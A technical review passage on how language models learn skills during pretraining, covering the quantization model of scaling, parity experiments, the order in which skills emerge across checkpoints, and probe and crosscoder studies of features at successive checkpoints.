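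In this model, the loss depends only on how many skills a language model has learned, so two language models with the same loss should have the same skills. That roughly matches the shared curve that Du and colleagues found for language models of three sizes.

### Five hundred parities

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is on, followed by 100 random bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and the answer is the parity of a fixed set of three random bits for that subtask. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of all examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

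They trained networks with a single hidden layer. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average over subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law. Varying the network's width or the amount of data gave similar results, though those for width were noisier. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, 2026) measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 two-bit parities. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median task.

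The theory predicts that a subtask ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as long. The average loss fell as *S*^(−0.45), while the theory predicts *S*^(−0.29). By a rough calculation, the faster learning of rare subtasks would change the predicted exponent to about −0.35. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because the formula assumes an endless supply of rarer subtasks, but the dataset has only 500.

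### Single tokens in language models

Nobody has a list of the skills that text requires, so the nearest equivalent of a subtask is a single token in its context. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they attribute to those tokens drawing on several skills.

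That explanation is hard to test, because the sum of enough small jumps can look like any gradual curve. The paper describes universal discreteness as probably its riskiest assumption and acknowledges that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one model of each size.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with rank roughly as a power law with exponent −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. This is weak support for the theory, because the same method gave −1.1 on the parity dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4.

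*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has much better data, from more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss over training and recorded the midpoint as the token's learning time. The same tokens dropped in loss at similar times in runs with different seeds. The drops had similar shapes once aligned by learning time, and the distribution of learning times was enough to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. Giving more weight to text whose tokens the model was about to learn made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

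This rules out one simple alternative, that every token's loss follows its own power law, but it is weaker evidence about how sudden the learning is. An S-shaped curve can fit a gradual drop or a sudden one, and a single curve per token can't capture the several smaller improvements that Michaud and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues use the curve to locate the main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

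### A network that provably learns this way

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly and don't disturb each other. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that both assumptions hold approximately for a two-layer network trained on a suitable target. The target is a sum of many terms, each of which depends on the input only through its own hidden direction. The *p*-th term has strength *a*_*p* = *p*^(−β).

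Let *s* be the squared overlap between one of the network's neurons and the direction it will eventually learn. In the simplest case, while *s* is small,

d*s*/d*t* = 8*as*², so *s*(*t*) = 1/(1/*s*₀ − 8*at*)

where *a* is the strength of the term and *s*₀ the starting overlap. The formula blows up at *t* = 1/(8*as*₀), which is roughly when the network learns the direction. If *s*₀ is 0.001, the overlap has reached only 0.01 after 90% of the wait and 0.1 after 99%. The loss barely changes until the end of the wait, then drops by an amount proportional to *a*².

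The network learns stronger terms first. If all the starting overlaps are equal, it learns the *p*-th term at a time proportional to *p*^β. The remaining loss is then proportional to the sum of *q*^(−2β) over all later terms *q*, which scales roughly as *p*^(1−2β). With β = 0.8, the total loss falls as *t*^(−0.75), even though each term's contribution drops abruptly.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the terms don't interfere. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) had already derived such laws, including the constants, for a simplified model in which the skills are separate by construction. In Ren's network, several neurons can be pulled toward the same direction, and all of them respond to the same overall error. The proof shows that neurons hardly affect each other while they are small. Once a neuron has fitted its term, that term no longer contributes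 to the error, so the other neurons stop being pulled toward it.

The target still consists of unrelated parts. Its directions are at right angles, no term builds on another, and none contains a simple clue that would shorten its plateau. The theorem shows that gradient descent can learn separate skills independently, but it doesn't establish whether the skills behind language are separate.

### Skills that wait for others

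Skills probably aren't independent of each other. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggested that a hierarchy might be more realistic, and *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) both criticize their model for treating skills as independent.

Learning one skill can delay learning another, even when the two are unrelated. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one appearing a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to improve quickly on it just as it finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect.

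Their explanation involves the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient moves every weight by the same amount. If the common skill contributes +1 to a weight's gradient and the rare skill contributes −0.1, the weight moves as if the rare skill didn't exist. Once the network has learned the common skill, the +1 disappears and the rare skill gets full-sized steps. Adam, the optimizer in the parity experiment and a standard choice for language models, behaves partly like this.

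Learning skills one at a time changes the predicted loss curve. If each skill takes the same time to learn and starts when the previous one ends, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps, *S*, and the reducible loss falls as *S*^(−α) instead of *S*^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 1, ten times as many steps would cut the reducible loss to a tenth, compared with about a third under the original assumption. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with the best-performing Adam settings, the exponents tended to fall between the two predictions. Both predictions are power laws, so a smooth loss curve is consistent with either.

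Other skills are learned later because they depend on an earlier one. Liu and colleagues trained a network to output three parities computed from 32 input bits: z₁z₂, z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄. It began to learn the third right after mastering the first two. The domino effect could also have explained this, so they replaced the third parity with the parity of four unrelated bits. The network learned this new parity much later, which is good evidence that it had been reusing the first two in some form to learn the original third.

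When skills have prerequisites, frequency no longer determines the order in which they are learned. Liu and colleagues simulated a chain in which the rarest skill had to come first and the most common one last, and the skills were learned in that order. In the theory of Minniti and colleagues, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that need it and κ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned.

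They tested this on tasks that combine two parities, where the answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and otherwise 1. A network that has learned neither parity can reach a loss of about 0.81 bits at best. Learning one parity determines the answer half the time and lowers the best possible loss to 0.5 bits. On one task, the loss paused near 0.5 bits when the network had learned only one parity, so an observer could have seen this precursor in the loss. The loss dropped again when the network learned the other parity.

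Whether a network uses such a stepping stone can depend on the data. In a version with simple tasks and harder ones built on them, Minniti and colleagues changed only how often each kind appeared. The network learned the simple tasks first when the two kinds were about equally common, but when the harder tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them before the simple tasks they were built on. A network can therefore learn the same skill through a particular precursor in one training run and without it in another.

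### Jumps hidden inside single examples

If predicting a token depends on several skills, even that token's loss curve can hide jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by example and also by direction in weight space. To estimate how much movement along a direction changed an example's loss, it multiplies the distance the weights moved between two checkpoints by the slope of the loss in that direction, then adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply, and groups examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

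They first tried this on a small transformer learning three-digit addition. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the sums that require a carry. In the best group for carrying, 51% of examples involved a carry, compared with 97% when they grouped by direction. The 97% is somewhat inflated because grouping by direction forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce one good group. About 36% of the groups found by direction had a sudden change after the average loss leveled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

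They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases that restate the noun before them. Its loss moved in the opposite direction to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The loss changed suddenly along single directions, while the full loss on the same examples fell smoothly.

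This is evidence that smooth learning can conceal abrupt changes in a model trained on real text, but a sudden change along one direction isn't a capability. Simultaneous changes along other directions may offset it, so the model's predictions may not suddenly improve. The researchers labeled the groups partly by hand and consider the best choice of directions an open question. The method needs very frequent checkpoints, which would be costly for large models.

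### Rare skills that small models keep losing

In the quantization model, small models lack rare skills because they have no room for them, and a learned skill is permanent. But in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found that small models can begin to learn a rare task many times and lose it each time.

In this theory, a network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency times the feature's strength within that task. A feature with strength 5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks above a feature with strength 0.04 in a task that makes up half the data, which has a utility of 0.02. In simulations, small networks learned some of a rare task from each batch that contained it, but training on common tasks erased this before the next such batch. Larger networks had already fitted the common tasks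 well, so those tasks produced weak gradients and erased less of the rare task.

Huang and colleagues checked this in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. They mixed two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition on 100 arbitrary tokens, into ordinary text. The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the rare versions. Spacing also mattered. Putting 100 examples in one batch out of every 100 left a higher loss than putting one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

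For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they also measured how similar the gradient from ordinary text was to the direction that would improve the task. In the model with 20 million weights, the similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely between batches. In the model with 1 billion weights, it was close to zero, so ordinary text hardly interfered with learning the task.

This is a plausible reason for some jumps between model sizes. It also makes precursors harder to find, because a small model could gain and lose one many times and show no trace of it at a checkpoint saved between batches. Huang and colleagues don't claim that interference explains everything. Larger models can also represent more and learn from fewer examples, and the invented tasks may not behave like skills that appear throughout ordinary text.

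### What the shape of the total leaves open

The total loss would also fall smoothly if every skill improved gradually, and theorists can predict the curve's shape without mentioning skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast the loss falls with more data by measuring how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The predictions closely match results from small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on two collections of text. A smooth, power-law loss curve is therefore not evidence for or against sudden learning.

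A skill that improves in a jump may still have had a precursor. The subtasks in multitask sparse parity are three-bit parities, and Barak and colleagues found that when a network learns a single parity of that size, its weights move throughout the plateau. In the example above from Ren's network, the overlap with a hidden direction grows tenfold during the first 90% of the wait, while the loss stays almost flat.

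The gradual parts can also be spread over many components. Barez and colleagues cite small transformers in which many attention heads slowly develop induction-like behavior, and their contributions largely add up. The score changes sharply because of their combined effect, so a researcher who tracked only one of those heads could see no sudden change.

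## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

If some skills can be learned only after others, as in the experiments with combined parities, a language model should acquire them in that order. Researchers can use public checkpoints to observe the order in models trained on ordinary text. They give every checkpoint the same questions, score the answers in the same way, and record when each skill first reaches a chosen level.

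The spacing of checkpoints can hide the order in which a model learns two skills. Suppose the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, and a model learns to capitalize words at 22 billion tokens and to write French translations in capitals at 38 billion. Both skills first show up at the 40-billion-token checkpoint, so they seem to arrive together. Widely spaced checkpoints can reliably show which skill came first only if the model learns them far apart in training.

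*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models give to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books" and "I love book". In the Pythia models, the probability of the correct forms began to rise within about the first 100 million tokens of training. OLMo 3 developed a similar preference for correct forms, but its developers released no checkpoints early enough to show when it began.

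Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also concluded that models learn word forms before word meanings. They estimated when a model learned a word's meaning by how closely its internal representation of the word resembled the one in the final checkpoint. This measure tends to give late dates because the resemblance is complete only at the end of training, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Checkpoints as unfinished models

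A checkpoint from the middle of a training run can also understate what a model could do with the data it has been trained on, because its weights haven't settled yet. Developers usually help them settle toward the end of training by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using models with 1 billion weights. They trained some on 20 or 40 billion tokens with a complete learning-rate schedule, and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then briefly fine-tuned every model and tested it on the easiest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

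| Model | Standard language tests | Easiest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The checkpoints did almost as well as the complete runs on the standard tests but much worse on the math problems. The complete runs show no real change in math performance between 20 and 40 billion tokens, although the checkpoints alone would suggest a decline. The exact gaps may not be typical, because they come from one model size and two comparisons. Still, if unfinished training hurts long solutions more than simple predictions, difficult skills will seem to appear too late relative to easy ones in checkpoint studies.

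### The order of 91 tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, by Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and colleagues, is the most direct study of the order in which models acquire skills. It proposes an "implicit curriculum hypothesis" that this order is stable, with simple skills appearing before the ones built from them.

The study uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and translating a word. Another 38 tasks chain these together. One is to translate "hola" into English and reverse the result, giving "olleh". Only an exact match counts as correct.

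The researchers studied models with 410 million to 13 billion weights from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia). They used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from all 300 billion for Pythia. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. In the main analysis, they count a task as having arrived at the first checkpoint where accuracy is above 80%, whether accuracy rose sharply or slowly.

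The first skills to appear were copying and answering simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. Changing letter case came next, then changing word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks appeared last or not at all.

To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by when they arrived in each model and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged .81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from .64 to .93. (The paper describes nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and its table of correlations includes an extra Pythia model.) The average was still .79 when a task had to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row to count as having arrived, so brief lucky scores don't explain the agreement.

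Tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place in its ranking, which may explain some of the correlation between models. Suppose two models fail on the same 40 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still average about .77, because they agree on which tasks come last. In this study, twelve composites require a reversed word as the answer, and models usually scored zero on them throughout. If those were the only shared failures among the 91 tasks, they would produce a correlation of about .34. Agreement on which tasks are too hard is a real regularity, but it isn't evidence that models learn the other tasks in the same order.

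The correlation fell to about .5 when the researchers instead dated each task by when a model first reached half, or 80%, of its own best score. For Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B it was below .1. Emmy Liu and colleagues explain that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model that never gets above 10% reaches half its best score at 5%. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but a fixed threshold also leaves more tasks tied for last place. Relative thresholds separate most of these tasks, so some of the lost agreement may have come from the ties rather than from the order in which models learned the tasks.

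### Composites that arrive before their parts

A composite task appeared no earlier than either of its two parts in 54 of 76 cases (71%). It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. If the three tasks appeared in random order, without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time, so the observed rate is well above chance.

But "no earlier" includes ties, and a composite that the model never learns always counts as a success. The twelve reversed-word tasks make up about a third of the composites. If they also account for a third of the 76 cases, they contribute around 24 automatic successes. Without them, about 30 of the remaining 52 cases, or 58%, would be in the predicted order.

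All three cases in which a composite skill appeared before both its parts involve finding a first letter. In the sample question for that skill alone, the input is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and the correct answer is "t". The composites apply the same step to a single word, which may well be easier. A part can therefore seem to appear late because its test is harder than the step the composite needs.

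Some composite tasks also have shortcuts. One asks for the last letter of a reversed word, which is just the first letter of the original. Another asks for the first letter of an English word's Spanish translation. For "hello" ("hola"), the answer is "h", which a model could get without knowing any Spanish. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* describes the dependencies as part of the task design and does not claim that models solve the tasks that way.

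The researchers also tested whether the models' internal activations reflect this order. For each task, they averaged a model's activations just before its answer, using only prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted each composite task's learning curve by combining the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar activations. Across 26 composite tasks, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged .68 to .84, depending on the model.

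These numbers make the predictions look better than they are, because any two curves that rise during training tend to be correlated. The researchers also report the typical error in predicted accuracy, which is more informative. This error was 7 to 20 percentage points when they predicted from all the other tasks, and it grew by 13.5 points on average when they used only simple ones. The best predictors of a composite task were therefore other composites, such as the same translation with a different change of case. The method also needs correct answers to the task being predicted, so it can't forecast a skill that the model doesn't yet have.

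### From order to dependence

Even if every composite skill appeared after its parts, this wouldn't show that the parts help a model learn it, because exact-match scoring can produce the same order. To turn "hello" into "BONJOUR" in two steps, a model has to get both the translation and the capitals right. Suppose its accuracy on each part rises by one percentage point every 4 billion tokens, with independent errors. Both parts reach 80% at 320 billion tokens, when the composite is at 64%. The composite reaches 80% about 38 billion tokens later, when each part is at 89%. In this example, the model learns nothing extra to combine the two steps, and neither part makes the other easier to learn.

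Frequency is another possible cause. French translations in capitals are rarer in ordinary text than other translations, so under the quantization model, a language model would learn them later even if the skills were independent.

Withholding a component skill from the training data could separate these explanations. Researchers could remove all ordinary translations between English and French from one model's training data, but keep or add translations in capitals. A second model would train on the same translations in capitals, with an equal amount of unrelated text removed instead. Practice with ordinary translation helps if the first model needs many more examples in capitals than the second to learn that task, and doesn't help if both need the same number. Removing all French would prove little, because a model that has never seen French words can't write them in capitals.

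Nobody appears to have done this with composite tasks like these in full pretraining. Emmy Liu and colleagues used existing models and withheld nothing. They describe 2023 work in which Chen and colleagues treated one skill as dependent on another if training on the second reduced the data needed to learn the first. This is the right kind of criterion, but that work was mainly about training after pretraining.

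Şahin and colleagues came closest to testing whether later skills depend on earlier ones, with the model whose training did little to encourage copying. It began to learn tasks that don't involve copying at about the usual time, even though copying is among the first skills to appear in all these models and so looks like a foundation for later in-context skills. But the small network that reused two parities to learn a third did depend on earlier learning, so dependence probably varies from skill to skill.

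Having the component skills may not be enough either. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models could often combine a newly learned operation with others they had practiced alongside it, succeeding in 63 and 62 of 72 cases in two training runs. They failed to combine operations they had learned separately. Training on a composite task can also improve its component skills. *Laying the Foundation First?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on problems that require arithmetic slightly improved the arithmetic itself.

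### Mathematics and the school curriculum

Teachers chose the order of topics in school mathematics partly because later topics rely on earlier ones. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024) wrote test problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, a US curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. They report that models learn these skills in an order that "measurably correlates" with the curriculum, even though the training text is in random order.

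Their results for Pythia 12B show how loose the match can be, because the model learned a sixth-grade skill without ever becoming good at most of what children learn before it. After 28,000 training steps, it did best at adding and subtracting within 5, which children learn in kindergarten. By 57,000 steps, it did as well, or nearly as well, on two kinds of first-grade word problem. Around the middle of training, it began to do well at the sixth-grade skill, evaluating powers such as squares and cubes. By the end, it had reached 30% accuracy on only seven of the 44 skills.

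Part of the early improvement was that the model began to answer at all. At first it often just repeated the question, but by 57,000 steps it often gave a response. The model could therefore have had a skill earlier without showing it.

Finished models also differ in ways that are inconsistent with a universal order. Gemma 7B and phi-2 have almost the same overall score on these problems, at 62% and 63%. But on two fourth-grade skills, Gemma gets 94% for arithmetic with large numbers and 19% for comparing fractions, while phi-2 gets 22% and 90%. Whichever skill normally comes first, one of these models learned the other without it. Their training data differ greatly, which suggests that the agreement among the models in Emmy Liu's study depends partly on how similar their training text is.

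Mishra and colleagues also found that models can fail to use a skill they have when it is part of a larger task. Phi-2 solved 57% of problems on multiplying and dividing fractions, but only 8% when it also had to answer follow-up questions, such as multiplying the result by another fraction. If each answer had the same independent chance of being right, it would have got both a problem and one follow-up right about 32% of the time. It tended to multiply all three numerators and all three denominators from scratch instead of starting from its own correct result, and this rarely worked.

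### From common words to longer patterns

Language models learn how likely each word is, the most basic thing they learn, in a much more uniform order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares over 1,400 checkpoints with simple statistics of the training text. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and included two designs, Mamba and RWKV, that don't use standard attention.

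The statistics are called n-gram probabilities. In the phrase "in the middle of the night", the 1-gram probability of "night" is how common the word is in general. Its 2-gram probability is how often it follows "the", and its 5-gram probability is how often it follows "the middle of the".

In every model, predictions first came to resemble the 1-gram probabilities, then the 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As predictions moved closer to the probabilities for each longer n-gram, they moved away from those for shorter ones. Models trained with different random seeds followed nearly the same path. When Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions had a correlation of at least .93 with each other from step 80 on.

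A formula combining a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. This share peaked very early in pretraining, when the model had learned little beyond which words are common. It later fell to little more than half in the largest models, which began to do better on standard tests around the same time. The formula presumably leaves out most of what makes those models useful.

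The progression from shorter to longer word patterns is the clearest staircase in ordinary pretraining. Each extra word of context improves predictions by itself, so gradient descent never has to find several words at once. The progression also fits the theory of Cagnetta and Wyart, in which a model needs more text to detect correlations over longer distances. Their theory could explain this order even if learning the shorter patterns didn't help with the longer ones. A model sees "the" followed by "night" far more often than it sees the whole five-word phrase, so it would learn the shorter pattern first either way.

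Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may make this sequence inevitable. Their evidence for transformers is strong, but their evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models trained on about 2 billion tokens. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later.

### The plateau before a model can recall facts

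Facts are a useful case because one fact seldom depends on another; knowing one person's birthplace, for example, doesn't help predict the next person's. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on sentences worded in ways the models had not seen for that person, so memorizing sentences didn't help.

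The models first learned how common each attribute value is, which gives the lowest loss possible without knowing anything about individuals. The loss then stayed at that level for a long time, and the length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. After the plateau, the models gradually learned who had which attributes. At the same time, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the data.

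Zucchet and colleagues then ran an intervention, which studies of order usually lack. They saved copies of a reference model at many points in its training, then trained new models from scratch, replacing each new model's attention patterns throughout training with those of one saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. While the score was flat, the reference model was therefore learning the attention patterns that the later skill needed.

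Attention patterns from very early in training, around steps 500 and 1,000, were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage the model attends to the words that show which attribute is coming, such as "works for", and largely ignores the person's name. This helps it guess a common employer, the simpler skill that always came first here, but slows down the next skill, learning who works where.

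The experiment supplies a precursor instead of withholding one, so it shows that learning where to look is the bottleneck but does not rule out other routes to the same skill. The researchers also shortened the plateau by changing only the data. The models got through it sooner when some people appeared much more often than others, though too much imbalance made them overfit. Models trained first on a small group of people and then on everyone had learned more facts by the end, particularly when there were many people to learn about. What they learned from the first group evidently carried over to the rest, even though the facts had nothing in common.

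## Features found inside language models at successive checkpoints

During training, a model may compute what an answer requires well before it gives the right answer. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the verb should be "are", not "is". To get this right, the model has to keep track of the plural subject, "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that the activations of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, distinguished singular from plural before the model could give the right verb. The last step in a language model compares the final activations with a table of weights called the readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The better a row matches the activations, the higher that token's probability. At training step 1,000, the model gave "is" a higher probability than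 the correct word, "are". When the researchers combined the same activations with the readout from the end of training, "are" became more probable than "is". The activations therefore already contained the distinction, but the readout at step 1,000 couldn't turn it into the right word.

In the Pythia models, the readout changes most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. To test whether its learning speed affects the gap between activations and answers, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner and barely changed the final loss. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests that when some very early skills appear to emerge depends on the readout.

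### How a probe works and what can fool it

To follow subject number through training with a probe, a researcher would:

1. Collect a few thousand sentence openings and label each one singular or plural.
2. Run them through a checkpoint and save the activations at the last word, from one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations, on some of the sentences.
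4. Test the classifier on the remaining sentences.
5. Repeat with a new classifier at every checkpoint, because the way the model represents number may change.

Pythia-1B has 2,048 activations at each position in each layer. With that many inputs, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 2,000 examples, so only its score on new sentences is informative. That score can still be misleading if a noun such as "keys" appears in both the training and test sentences, because the probe can learn to label that word "plural" without finding a general representation of number. He et al. therefore kept all prompts with the same noun in the same set.

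Researchers can check for this kind of memorization with arbitrary labels. They assign each noun a label by coin toss, keep it fixed, and retrain the probe on these labels. Any success on new sentences must then come from recognizing individual words. A probe that scores 95% on grammatical number and 55% on arbitrary labels has found something general, but if it scores 90% on the arbitrary labels, it may mostly be memorizing.

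The comparison with an untrained network described earlier also matters here, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. If the probe scores 85% on the random network and 92% on a trained checkpoint, most of the information it uses was available before training.

Even a probe that passes these tests may read something the model doesn't use, like the digit whose removal changed nothing in 16-bit addition. If removing a feature does change the predictions, the model may still not have needed it to *learn* the skill. A feature could form early and become entangled with everything the model learns later, so that removing it would worsen the predictions even though the model would have learned the skill just as well without it.

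In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied a broad set of tests to about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained linear classifiers to read grammatical labels, such as parts of speech, from the activations. On average, 97% of the improvement in reading these labels came within the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, RoBERTa took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It learned little of the reasoning tested. When it had to choose a word such as "always" or "never" for sentences like "A chicken ___ has horns", it scored best before any training.

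Grammar does seem to come early, because RoBERTa quickly learned to score grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones for most kinds of sentence. That test measures the model's predictions, as did all the others except the one for grammatical labels, which read its activations. The early result for grammar therefore doesn't depend only on comparing what a model represents with what it can express. After the first 12,800 steps, the checkpoints were 20,000 steps apart, which is too far to tell whether any of this knowledge arrived suddenly.

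### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A probe finds only features that a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from the activations, and it can reconstruct the activations for any token from a few of those features. But researchers can't reliably match features between dictionaries learned separately for two checkpoints. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints.

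For each token in a text, the crosscoder takes the activations from all the checkpoints and calculates a single strength *f*ᵢ for each feature. It then reconstructs the activations **x** at each checkpoint *c*:

**x**_*c* ≈ **b**_*c* + *f*₁**w**₁,_*c* + *f*₂**w**₂,_*c* + …

Each **w** is a direction in the activations, and **b** is a constant. The strengths are the same for every checkpoint, but the directions can differ. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with each feature's strength times the length of its **w**. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero for any one token. It also shrinks a feature's **w** toward zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations, so the length of **w** across checkpoints shows when the feature appears and fades.

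The shared strengths can make a feature seem to appear earlier than it does. Suppose the last checkpoint represents plural subjects in general, while an early one represents only the word "keys". Since "keys" is often a plural subject, the early activations partly match the later feature, and the crosscoder may give that feature some length at the early checkpoint. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating crosscoder features as the true features of a network, because they are only approximations.

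### Features that appear, persist and fade

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. A crosscoder gives each feature a decoder vector at every checkpoint, and they used linear probes to check whether the vector's length tracks the feature's strength. Most features fell into two groups. Some existed in the random starting network, typically responded to one particular token, and slowly faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000, and most of these persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints.

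Before step 1,000, the loss was already falling fast as the models learned the 1-gram and 2-gram probabilities described earlier, and it came close to the lowest value possible with those alone. Around step 1,000, the directions of most features also changed almost completely. This change may have been less sudden than it appears, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, during which the models read about a billion tokens.

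Some features grew abruptly and others gradually. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for continuing a repeated pattern mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after induction heads usually form. Induction heads are a general copying mechanism, while many of these features may cover particular words or contexts, so the model could start copying suddenly and then extend the ability over a long period.

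Ge and colleagues also traced which features help Pythia-160M match the verb to its subject in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The features that contributed most then changed as training continued. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it.

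Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared fewer checkpoints in three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by its total across checkpoints. The table shows these shares for some of Pythia's features.

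| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on particular fragments early in training and more on broader grammatical classes later. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but new features continued to replace older ones. In BLOOM, features shared between languages, especially English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, gradually replaced features for a single language.

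The effects in the table are estimates from gradients. To check them, Bayazit and colleagues removed the most important features one at a time, and the actual effects mostly ranked the features in nearly the same order. The crosscoder misses part of what the finished model uses. When the researchers replaced the activations at 286 billion tokens with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 0.54.

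The fragment detectors are plausible precursors of the grammatical features, since a model could learn to recognize "vans", "men" and "women" separately and then group them, but nobody has shown that this happens. The fragment detectors may instead be an easier way to get some sentences right, which the model stops using once it learns a better one.

### Suppressing a precursor during training

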